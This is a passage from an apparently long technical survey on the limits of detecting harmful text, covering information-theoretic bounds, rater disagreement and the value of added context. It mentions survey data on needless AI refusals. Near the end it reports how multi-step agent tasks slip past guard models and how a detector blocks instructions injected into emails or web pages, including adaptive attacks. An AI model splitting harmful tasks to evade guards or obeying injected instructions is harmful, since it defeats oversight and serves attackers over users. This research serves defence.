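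The theorem behind this test is less secure than the first one. It places marker points at least twice the permitted error apart and assumes that any sufficiently close guess has the same nearest marker as the true value. This assumption can fail when the true value lies near the midpoint between two markers. With markers at 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.5, a guess of 0.55 for a true value of 0.45 is close enough, but the guess is nearest to 1 and the true value is nearest to 0. Harm labels are categories, so this problem does not affect the bounds used for them.

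None of these experiments concerned harm, and a limit on recovering meaning from text does not set the same limit on detecting harm. A reader may be unsure whether the missing subject of "have chewing gum?" is "you" or "they" and still be certain that the question is harmless. If the meaning determines the harm label, uncertainty about the label is never larger than uncertainty about the meaning and can be much smaller.

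### Information a detector can use

Mutual information describes what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, and real detectors extract less. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes this into account. They choose a class of models V, such as all classifiers based on word counts, and find the lowest average log-loss that any model in the class can reach:

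H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of log₂(1/f(y|x)) over models f in V

Usable information is the improvement over the best model in the class that ignores the text:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class that can still learn the base rate, it is the same or lower.

The requests "tell me how to help, not hurt, her" and "tell me how to hurt, not help, her" contain the same words, but only the second is harmful. If the two are equally common, the mutual information between the text and the label is 1 bit. A classifier based on word counts gets 0 bits because the counts are identical. Adding a feature that records which word follows "not" raises the usable information to 1 bit without changing the mutual information between the text and the label.

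Processing can raise usable information, sometimes by a lot. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with any label as the original because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A language model, however, can predict almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. They describe this increase as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because a new feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

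*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by distinguishing between the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn and the part that looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator, for example, looks random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks its seed.

Decoding a disguised request or reasoning before a verdict may therefore help a guard model. Anwar and colleagues likewise suggest that monitors may do well with a model's reasoning partly because the relevant facts are easier to decode there than in its final output. But these steps cannot raise usable information above the mutual information I(Y;X).

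### Whether harm can be specified at all

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a much stronger claim: that no specification of harm can be complete, whatever information it draws on. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let K be the information in a system's specification. Young states as a theorem that if the truth is external to the system, then:

I(O;K) < H(O)

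The proof sketch is by contradiction. Because O is external, it contains information that K lacks. But to capture O perfectly, K would have to determine O completely, so O could contain no such information.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Something external to a system can still be fully determined by what the system contains. Suppose moderators at another company count a post as harmful exactly when it includes a word from a published list. A detector with that list agrees with them on every post, so I(O;K) equals H(O).

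Young also argues from the ambiguity of the word "harm", and calls the entropy of the meanings people attach to it semantic entropy. If semantic entropy is above zero, the argument goes, then H(O) is too, so the specification must fall short. The last step does not follow, because a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and anyone watching can still record the result perfectly.

A weaker claim holds. If judges who know all the facts still disagree, H(Y|X,C) is above zero, and no detector can predict every judge's verdict. Young's example of medical triage may be such a case. A hospital must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and people can disagree about which choice does less harm. But how common such disagreement is remains an empirical question, and Young acknowledges that the framework offers limited guidance on it. In Young's hypothetical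 test, 1,000 triage cases have 0.8 bits of uncertainty and a system captures 0.4. That result would show that this system falls short, but a better one might capture all 0.8.

### Limits on computation

Other impossibility results for guardrails concern computation instead of information. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any string of characters, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. For example, a ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program.

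Limits on computation and limits on information apply in different cases. A program's text and input together determine what the program will do, so H(Y|X) is zero and the difficulty lies in working out the answer. Unlimited computing power would not help a detector decide whether "find vulnerabilities in my code" is a harmful request, because the answer is not in the text.

The results also differ in what they imply about error rates. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, but those outputs could almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem sets no minimum above zero for the average error. They also point out that an exact guard exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length, but they cite cryptographic work showing that an efficient filter need not exist even when an exact one does. By contrast, the binary Fano bound sets a minimum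 average error above zero when H(Y|X) is above zero.

### Different populations, different limits

Each of these bounds applies to one population of texts and labels. If 10% of the people who send a given request are malicious, the request leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. On a platform for security professionals where only 1% are malicious, the same request leaves 0.081 bits. The limit therefore depends on who the users are. Attackers who learn which wording gets through can also change the limit.

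*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that estimates of usable information also assume that the data used to fit the model and the held-out data come from the same distribution, so an estimate from last year's traffic may not hold for this year's.

The bounds also do not show how close any current detector is to the limit. Anwar and colleagues give two reasons why a real monitor of AI reasoning falls short of an ideal one. It may misjudge what the reasoning implies about the model's output (the information gap), or it may misjudge whether a given output is bad (elicitation error). They expect elicitation error to dominate for current language models, and more capable monitors or better prompts could reduce it. A harm detector that misses 20% of harmful messages might be at the text-only limit or far below it. Finding out which requires estimating H(Y|X) for the messages the detector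 receives.

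## Estimating the limit on real data

If a platform received the same message thousands of times and knew which copies were harmful, it could count them to measure how much uncertainty the text leaves. But most messages occur only once, with a single label, so researchers estimate the limit from indirect evidence, such as several people's labels for one text or the labels of similar texts.

### What a leaderboard can show

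A detector's score on held-out texts bounds the limit from one side only. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, subtract a trained model's log-loss on test data from the entropy of whatever it predicts. They show that the result is a lower bound on the mutual information:

H(Y) − loss ≤ I(Y;X)

The bound holds because the expected loss is H(Y|X) plus a nonnegative penalty for wrong probabilities. On a small test set, the estimate can still exceed the true value by chance.

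Suppose half the texts in a test set are harmful, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and the best available detector has a log-loss of 0.3 bits. The texts then supply at least 0.7 bits of information about the labels, and the Bayes error is at most 15%. The Bayes error could be zero, because the log-loss doesn't show how much of the 0.3 bits comes from ambiguous texts and how much from the detector's mistakes.

If new detectors keep getting about the same score, that doesn't prove they have reached the limit. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a known limit, in which two classes overlap along a single variable, so no classifier can be right more than 75% of the time. A large neural network and an unconstrained random forest did worse than smaller versions of the same models, even with plenty of data. Someone who looked only at the large models would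 have placed the limit too low.

Detectors' scores can also level off at a similar point because the detectors rely on the same cues. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), 50 potentially offensive words contain most of the label information that BERT, an early language model, can use in one popular hate-speech dataset. Models that learn those words may get similar scores while missing subtler cases.

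Well-calibrated probabilities from a detector are also not enough to estimate the limit. If half the texts are harmful, a detector that scores every text 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores would imply a Bayes error of 50% even if every text is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) warn against this mistake in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*.

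### Repeated human labels

When several people label each text, their disagreement gives an estimate that doesn't depend on any detector. The basic method has four steps:

1. Several raters label each text independently.
2. The researcher estimates p, the share of all such raters who would call the text harmful.
3. The best single answer sides with the larger share, so its error on that text is p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.
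4. The average of these errors over all texts is the lowest error any text-only detector can reach when a randomly chosen rater's label counts as correct.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, applying the Fano bound to each text separately gives exactly the error in step 3.

This estimate is based on raters' judgments, which may not be the label an operator cares about. Five raters might all call "find vulnerabilities in my code" harmless even if a tenth of the people who send it mean harm. The estimated minimum error for this request would then be zero, but the minimum error for detecting intent would be 10%.

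### Five raters who split 3–2

Suppose five raters judge a message and three call it harmful. The naive estimate treats the 60–40 split as the true probabilities. "Harmful" is then the best answer, with an error probability of 0.40, and the text leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the label.

Across many texts, this method underestimates the minimum error. If the whole population of raters were evenly divided on a text, any answer would be wrong half the time. But five raters cannot divide evenly. They would split 3–2 in 20 cases out of 32, 4–1 in 10 and 5–0 in 2, so the naive estimate would average 0.31 instead of 0.50. The same calculation for other texts gives:

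| Raters who would call the text harmful | True minimum error | Average naive estimate from five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Ushio and colleagues prove that the naive estimate is never too high on average, whatever the number of raters. Its bias is inversely proportional to the number of raters for clear-cut texts, but only to the square root of that number for texts that divide raters evenly. With 20 raters, the estimate for an evenly dividing text would still be about 0.09 too low on average.

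For one particular 3–2 vote, however, the right correction can be downward. The vote may come from a text that most people would call harmful, just as a unanimous vote may come from a text that divides people. Inoshita combines each vote with information from the whole dataset about how divided the raters usually are. If every value of p from 0 to 1 were equally common, the formula would give:

| Vote | Naive estimate | Corrected estimate |
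|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 4–1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The three kinds of vote would be equally common under that assumption. Most of the correction comes from the unanimous votes, because the naive estimate assumes that nobody would disagree with them.

### Estimates for offensive language

Inoshita applied these corrections to MD-Agreement, a collection of 10,753 texts in which five raters judged whether each text was offensive. The naive estimate of the minimum error was 0.173, and correcting for the small number of raters raised it to as much as 0.212.

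Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness, which the limit should not include. In Inoshita's noise model, each rater usually reports a real reading of the text and otherwise labels it at random. The average rate of random labels, estimated by comparing raters across many texts, was about 15%. Removing this noise from the naive estimate lowered the minimum error to 0.137.

A publicly available classifier had an error of 0.332 on the same data. Inoshita defines reachability as the minimum error divided by the classifier's error, which is the share of the classifier's errors that no text-only detector could avoid. Reachability was 0.413 with the lowest estimate of the minimum error, and 0.618 or 0.640 with two corrected estimates. The classifier had not been trained on this dataset. One that had would probably make fewer errors, so a larger share of them would be unavoidable.

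Reachability depends on the classifier as well as the data. On GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, one method of estimating the minimum error rate gave reachability values from 0.732 for the language model GPT-4o-mini to 1.009 for the best of four fine-tuned classifiers. The estimated minimum was the same for all five, so the values differed only because the classifiers' error rates did. A value above 1 means that a classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimate is too high or that test labels leaked into training.

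The choice of estimator mattered even more. For a single classifier on GoEmotions, reachability ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator, so the same error rate could be interpreted as leaving plenty of room for improvement or none. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of this classifier's errors were unavoidable.

A range is safer than a single number, as simulations with a known true minimum show. With five raters per text and a true minimum of 0.261, the naive estimate was 0.044 too low on average and a standard correction was 0.040 too high. The range between them contained the true minimum in all 100 simulated datasets. Inoshita's preferred estimator was off by only 0.003, but the simulated data followed the kind of distribution it assumes.

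### Overlap in a feature space

When each text has only one label, a researcher can use the labels of similar texts in place of repeated labels. Franco and colleagues do this to measure classifiability, which is how well any classifier could separate the classes in a dataset. They find each item's nearest neighbours and calculate the share with the most common label. If 12 of a text's 16 neighbours are labelled harmful, that text contributes 0.75. The average over all items is the estimated highest achievable accuracy.

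The measure, though described as entropy-based, estimates the Bayes error directly. With the chosen normalisation, the entropy at each point reduces to one minus the share of the most common label nearby.

To estimate the limit from numerical features, a researcher would first need an encoder to convert the text into those features, and the resulting limit would apply to the features rather than the text itself. If the features were word counts, for example, the limit would leave out whatever word order reveals about harm. By the data processing inequality, a better encoder can raise the limit for the features, but never above the limit for the text.

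Franco and colleagues say that no classifier can exceed their limit, whatever its architecture or amount of data. That can hold only for classifiers that receive the same features, and only if the limit is known exactly. On several real datasets, ordinary classifiers beat the estimate. In one of these, a set of car evaluations, six attributes fully determine the label, so the true limit was 100%. But cars with similar attributes often had different labels, so the estimate was well below the classifiers' accuracy.

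The result also depends on how a researcher defines "near". As the permitted distance shrinks, each item is eventually its own only neighbour, and the estimate rises to 100% even if the labels are thoroughly mixed. Increasing the distance eventually makes all items neighbours, which lowers the estimate to the share of the most common label. That share is already close to 100% when harm is rare, so the measure is not very informative in that case.

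### Adjusting scores for disagreement

Most test sets reduce several labels to a majority vote, which can make a contested task look almost solved. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead compared detectors with each rater's settled opinion, the label that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Their main example was 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between four and ten people had judged whether each comment was toxic, and some had judged the same comment twice.

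The method has three steps:

1. **Measure self-contradiction.** If a rater departs from their settled opinion with probability f, two of their labels for the same comment differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
2. **Correct the vote.** If a share p of the labels are "toxic", the share of raters whose settled opinion is "toxic" is (p − f)/(1 − 2f).
3. **Score against individuals.** The researcher draws about ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and compares the detector's output with all of them.

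For comments with a 6–4 vote, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This makes f about 0.18 and changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority label. Against majority votes, its AUROC is 1, and the best published model scored 0.95. Against individual opinions, the oracle's AUROC was 0.73. A real model's AUROC fell from 0.973 against majority votes to 0.726 against individual opinions. The drop was much smaller for less contested tasks. When raters chose which meaning of a word a sentence used, the oracle's accuracy against individual opinions was 99.7%.

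The figure of 0.73 depends on the noise estimate. It was 0.70 without correcting for self-contradiction and 0.81 when Gordon and colleagues estimated f by predicting each rater's labels from those of similar raters. When they checked the method on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, the correction moved the AUROC only 35.5% of the way towards the value calculated from those people's most frequent labels.

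A detector with graded scores could exceed the oracle's AUROC of 0.73, although Gordon and colleagues present the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. In a dataset with equal numbers of three kinds of comment, which 0%, 40% and 60% of raters consider toxic, an oracle that flags only the last kind has an AUROC of 0.70. Scoring each comment by the share of raters who consider it toxic raises the AUROC to 0.80, because it also ranks the second kind above the first. The oracle's 0.73 is therefore a limit for detectors that output only the majority label.

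### Noise or different values

Whether disagreement among raters belongs in the limit depends on its cause. Better labelling would remove disagreement caused by carelessness and raise the estimated limit, but even careful raters would disagree if they had different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo argue for the second explanation in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of the 950 test posts on which raters disagreed, 42.6% had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones.

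This pattern does not rule out noise, because "offensive" lies between the other two categories in severity and careless raters would also confuse it most often. The study's significance test shows that disagreement rates differ between the three categories, but not why they differ.

The raters also highlighted the words that supported their labels, which gives better evidence against misreading. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of raters who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 73.1% of pairs, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Most of these raters had evidently noticed the same content but judged its severity differently. However, a rater whose judgment varies from day to day could produce the same result, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot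 separate stable thresholds from noise with three raters per post. They are less cautious in their workshop abstract, where they write that raters differ because "they hold different values about where hate begins".

*The Reliability Fallacy* (2025) takes the opposite view of the same dataset, treating the disagreement as a data-integrity problem and majority voting as a source of noise. Either explanation could account for the low accuracy of detectors on contested posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT classifiers, one on majority labels, one on the proportions of raters who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each rater. Their accuracy was only 55% to 61% on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive.

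That may be close to the best possible result. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three raters split 2–1, the majority chooses "hateful" 60% of the time. A detector that always answered "hateful" would therefore match the recorded label in 60% of such cases, and no change in training could improve on that.

Evidence from other datasets suggests that much of the disagreement is stable. In the Jigsaw data, removing self-contradiction raised the oracle's AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.73, so most of the disagreement remained. Inoshita's noise correction reduced the minimum error for offensiveness by about a fifth. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked categories of harmful prompts almost identically (correlation 0.99), but their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They seem to have agreed on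 the order of severity but applied different thresholds.

Stable differences between raters can come from different values, but also from a rater consistently misunderstanding the instructions. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic language in context, sorted disagreements by cause, with separate categories for errors and differences of perspective. The sorting was often difficult because a disagreement on one question could follow from a disagreement on another.

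### Predicting a named group's judgment

If groups of raters set different thresholds for harm, an operator can raise the limit by specifying which group's judgment the detector should predict. The detector needs no further information about the message or its author, because the choice of group is part of the definition of Y.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. In group A, 20% of raters consider a particular post harmful, while in group B, 90% do. Overall, 34% of raters consider it harmful, so the best prediction for a random rater is "harmless", which is right 66% of the time. A detector that predicts only group A's judgments can be right 80% of the time, and one that predicts only group B's can be right 90%.

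*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) applies this idea to hate speech by predicting how the group that a statement targets would rate it. A majority vote can hide that group's view if few of the raters belong to it.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate label for each group of raters while filtering out careless answers. In simulations with 80% of raters in one group and 20% in another, standard ways of combining labels recovered the larger group's opinions but missed more of the smaller group's as the two disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both. However, it assumes that everyone in a group shares one true opinion of each text, so it treats all disagreement within a group as error. Estimating a limit from its output would make every group look perfectly predictable.

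Dividing raters into groups also leaves fewer labels for each estimate. Two raters from a group split evenly on an item agree half the time, so the naive estimate of the minimum error averages 0.25 when the true value is 0.50. Some of the apparent benefit of naming a group may therefore come from a larger downward bias in the estimate.

Group membership may also explain less than it seems to. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies predicted ratings better after adding raters' demographics to the text, but did not compare this with identifying each rater. The models might have learned individual raters' habits rather than anything their groups share.

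Predicting each group's judgments separately does not remove the conflict when a platform must make one decision about a post. In the example, removing the post would match the judgment of 90% of group B and 20% of group A, while leaving it up would match that of 10% of group B and 80% of group A.

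## What context outside the text adds

When the text leaves a harm label uncertain, other inputs can sometimes settle it. Each has a cost in money, delay or privacy.

### Requests that suit honest and malicious senders

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* includes a survey of 95 people about seven everyday requests that both ordinary and malicious users might make. In one, a person asks about common gaslighting tactics to check whether someone is manipulating them. In another, a parent asks for the names of pornographic sites to block. The researchers told respondents that refusing could turn away ordinary users and that answering could help malicious ones.

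| Subject of the request | Leaned towards refusing | Neutral or unsure | Leaned towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting tactics | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Common scams | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| How scammers get personal data | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| A burglary in the news | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| A hacked website in the news | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| A bomb made in a school laboratory | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
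| Pornographic sites to block | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

These preferences don't show how often malicious people send such requests. A respondent might want a model to refuse a request that is nearly always innocent, because the rare harmful answer would do great damage. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. That may be why the bomb question got five times as many votes for refusal as the gaslighting question.

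Needless refusals seem to be common, since 66.3% of respondents said they had encountered one. A model can avoid some of them by explaining a subject without giving usable instructions. The paper also suggests that a user's history might help separate the two kinds of sender, but it did not test this.

### New information or easier reading

An extra input can add information only if it can differ between two messages with identical text, as a user's verified role can. A glossary of the slang in a message would be the same for both, so it can only make the information already in the text easier to use.

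| Extra input | Can it differ between identical texts? |
|---|---|
| Earlier posts in the conversation | Yes |
| Background knowledge generated from the post | Only through random variation unrelated to harm |
| The model's reply | Yes, if the model varies or samples its replies at random |
| Other steps of the same task | Yes |
| The surrounding document and the user's request | Yes |
| Account history | Yes |
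| Verified role | Yes |

A model's judgment of its own conversation resembles the glossary, because the model computes it from the conversation.

Context must differ between identical texts to help detect which are harmful, but that difference must also be related to harm. The last digit of an account number, for example, differs between senders but has no bearing on harm.

### Earlier posts in the conversation

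The post "Keep the hell out" looks hostile, unless the post before it asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos (2021) give this example in *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection*, where they measure how often context changes how toxic a comment seems. They took 10,000 online comments, each already rated by about ten people who hadn't seen the conversation. Five new raters then judged each comment together with its parent, the post before it in the thread. A comment's toxicity score was the share of its raters who found it toxic.

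When raters could see the remark a comment answered, the score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.2% and rose for 9.6%. Large changes were rare, but one reply that accused another user of racism went from 70% to 0%. When Xenos and colleagues reduced the scores to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

Some of the score changes probably come from the different numbers of raters. If one rater in ten finds a comment toxic, its score is 10%, which a panel of five cannot reproduce. Smaller panels also miss rare opinions more often. For a comment that 5% of all people would call toxic, whether or not they saw its parent comment, moving from ten raters to five would lower the score 31% of the time and raise it 21% of the time. The fact that more scores fell than rose is therefore weak evidence that context makes comments seem milder.

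Xenos and colleagues also gave the parent posts to Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. Its average error clearly fell only for comments whose scores had changed by at least 0.2. Adding the parent posts made no visible difference across all comments, because most comments did not depend on them. Perspective was trained on labels from people who never saw a parent post, so a detector trained with context might gain more.

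Fetching context only where it matters would use fewer resources. A BERT model given only the comment predicted whether it was sensitive to context with an AUROC of 0.80. A reader can tell that some comments, such as a bare "NO!!", depend on something earlier, but can't tell what it is.

*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) reports a better controlled experiment on 10,759 YouTube comments about COVID-19. The same ten trained annotators read whole discussion threads in order in one round and single comments in random order in the other. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody labelled the same comment twice.

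With context, agreement between annotators rose by an average of 3.5 points on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. It rose for eight of the ten annotators, and the improvement was clearer for replies than for comments that started a thread. Ljubešić and colleagues considered the costs of annotating with and without context comparable, since the annotators read the same comments either way.

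Context raised the number of hateful labels in this experiment and lowered the share of comments labelled acceptable by 2.5 percentage points. In 62 pairs of labels, an annotator with context called a comment violent and one without it called the comment acceptable, while the reverse happened in 23 pairs. One comment suggested disinfecting "the room with a bomb". Annotators who knew that the video showed a US president meeting members of Congress called the comment violent, while those who didn't know called it acceptable. Most of the sharpest disagreements depended on the subject of the video and the thread as a whole. Annotators shown only the parent posts would have missed much of that context.

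In the 2021 dataset, adding context lowered scores more often than it raised them, although Ljubešić and colleagues cite the dataset as evidence that context makes comments look more hateful. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes another study, in which context cut the share of tweets labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the conversations and the raters.

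Higher agreement among annotators who see the context suggests that context removes some of the uncertainty that a researcher using repeated labels would otherwise attribute to the text. It doesn't prove that their labels are more accurate, because a hostile thread could push two annotators towards the same severe label for an innocent comment.

Adding context from the conversation has improved some detectors but not others. Brook and Markov list earlier studies in which titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. In the study of tweets, however, adding every relevant post made the detector worse.

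### Background knowledge generated from the post

Conversations are often missing from datasets, so Brook and Markov had a language model write background notes instead. They used 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups, many of which express hatred by implication. Their best system works in three steps:

1. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a post and writes a short note about its background.
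2. An encoder turns the post and the note into two separate lists of 768 numbers.
3. A small classifier reads both lists and predicts whether the post is hateful.

| Input or method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini asked directly for a label | 0.70 |
| Post alone | 0.72 |
| Post and notes on the names in it | 0.73 |
| Post and data from ConceptNet, a fixed knowledge base | 0.74 |
| Post and notes written from the whole post | 0.75 |

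The gain over the post alone was 3 points, and the fixed knowledge base had already supplied 2 of them. How the system combined the note and the post also mattered. Notes averaged 78 tokens and posts 17, and the score was 0.73 when Brook and Markov joined each note and post into one text before encoding.

Gemini wrote each note from the post and from knowledge that was the same for every post, so the notes only made existing information easier for a small classifier to use. This gain therefore doesn't show that the posts lacked information. A search of the day's news could add information, because the same words can mean something different the day after an attack.

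The notes also caused new errors. The system missed 158 hateful posts that the classifier had caught from the post alone, or 3.6% of the test set, and it wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones, or 4.4%. One of the harmless posts was a warning that joining the "groypers", a far-right movement, ruins lives. Brook and Markov suggest that the long note about the movement's hateful ideas outweighed the warning. Gemini was instructed to provide background related to hate speech, which may have made it more likely to find some.

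On a dataset of memes, adding notes written by Gemini raised a classifier's macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. Without the notes, the classifier received only the words in each meme and a caption of the picture, whereas Gemini wrote the notes from the meme itself. Some of the 6-point gain may therefore come from visual details that the caption left out, which would be new information.

### The model's reply

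Mishra and colleagues found that prompt labels and reply labels often disagree. They also tested how much the reply helps a detector, using 6,998 prompt–reply pairs, of which 3.56% were harmful. They trained five classifiers on prompts with full replies, then tested each with and without the reply, choosing a separate threshold for each case.

| Classifier | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with reply | Harm caught, prompt only | Harm caught, with reply |
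|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 46.5% | 64.4% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 45.9% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| LAYA | 47.8% | 60.3% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| WildGuard | 49.0% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 87.6% |

Given only the prompt, four of the five classifiers had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. When they were also given the reply, all five caught more harm and raised fewer false alarms.

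The comparison probably overstates what the reply adds. The classifiers were trained only on prompts with replies, and one trained on prompts alone might do better when given only a prompt. Llama Guard 3 seems to have relied on the reply so heavily that it flagged almost at random without it.

A reply can add information in the strict sense only if the prompt does not already determine it. In this study it could, because seven different models answered each prompt. If one known model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, an ideal detector could work out the reply in advance and would learn nothing from seeing it. A real detector would still benefit, because running the model is far easier than predicting its output from the prompt.

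Replies are less useful for judging intent, because a correct list of vulnerabilities in a piece of code reads the same whether a developer or a criminal asked for it.

A system that waits for the full reply may waste compute generating text it then discards. But the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-reply performance after reading only 30% of a reply, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. For Llama Guard 3, that area was about 0.05 with no reply, 0.78 after 30% of the reply and 0.885 after the full reply.

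Stopping a reply partway can still expose the user to some harmful text. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the opening until after a first check, which adds a short delay, and keeping prompt filters for the most severe subjects. A reply with a harmless opening could also pass an early check. Mishra and colleagues did not run the complete system, so it is unknown how much harmful text would appear before a stop.

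### Several steps of a task

AI agents that operate a computer often receive a task as a series of instructions, and each instruction can look routine even when the task as a whole is harmful. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 such tasks for *AgentHazard*. They gave four guard models the first instruction alone, then the first two, and so on, without showing them what the agent did.

| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
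|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

The table shows the share of tasks flagged as unsafe. Of the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, Llama Guard flagged 34.95% after the fourth step. This is higher than its result for all steps because it excludes the shorter tasks.

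If X is a single step, the other steps are context and can add information about the overall aim. If X is the whole series, the guards had all of it and still missed at least 73% of the tasks. Human reviewers had checked that the tasks depended on several steps, so a careful reader could presumably recognise many of the harmful combinations. The misses are therefore better evidence of the guards' weaknesses than of the text-only limit. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the guards' training data, because a Qwen guard with 8 billion parameters did no better than one with 0.6 billion.

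Every task in the test was harmful. Without harmless tasks of similar length, it is unclear how much of the increase came from recognising harm and how much from flagging longer inputs more readily.

An agent's actions may provide evidence of harm that is missing from its instructions. When one model ran the tasks in the coding tool Claude Code, a judge model rated its behaviour harmful after the first step in 33.5% of cases. The judge had an advantage over the guards, though, because Feng and colleagues had told it the harmful objective.

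### The surrounding document

An agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions in them that its user never gave. "Send the invoice to this address" could be part of the job or an attacker's addition. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, therefore judge each sentence against the rest of the document and the user's request:

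1. An encoder converts the sentence alone into 1,024 numbers.
2. The encoder converts the request and the whole document into another 1,024 numbers, then repeats this with the sentence removed.
3. The system subtracts the second of these document lists from the first, which measures how much the sentence changes the whole.
4. A small classifier reads the sentence's own numbers and the difference, and the system deletes the sentence if the score exceeds 0.5.

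Liu and colleagues tested the detector with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of complex tasks, they also removed each kind of context in turn. In adaptive attacks, an attacking model uses earlier failures to rewrite the attack.

| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
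| Full context | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Without the user's request | 28.3% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| Without the surrounding text | 16.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% |

Without the surrounding text, the detector stopped slightly more attacks but deleted so much that the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. Context helped here mainly by reducing false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simpler tasks, all three versions performed about equally well.

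The size of the benefit is uncertain. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, the full detector deletes fewer sentences, so the agent should complete at least as many tasks as at the usual threshold. It completed fewer, 23.3% compared with 36.7%. Chance can apparently produce differences of more than ten points, so the gap between 36.7% and 16.7% may also be partly noise.

Average running time on AgentDyn was only 5% longer than with no defence, while some of the other defences that Liu and colleagues tested took around three times as long as no defence.

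### Account history

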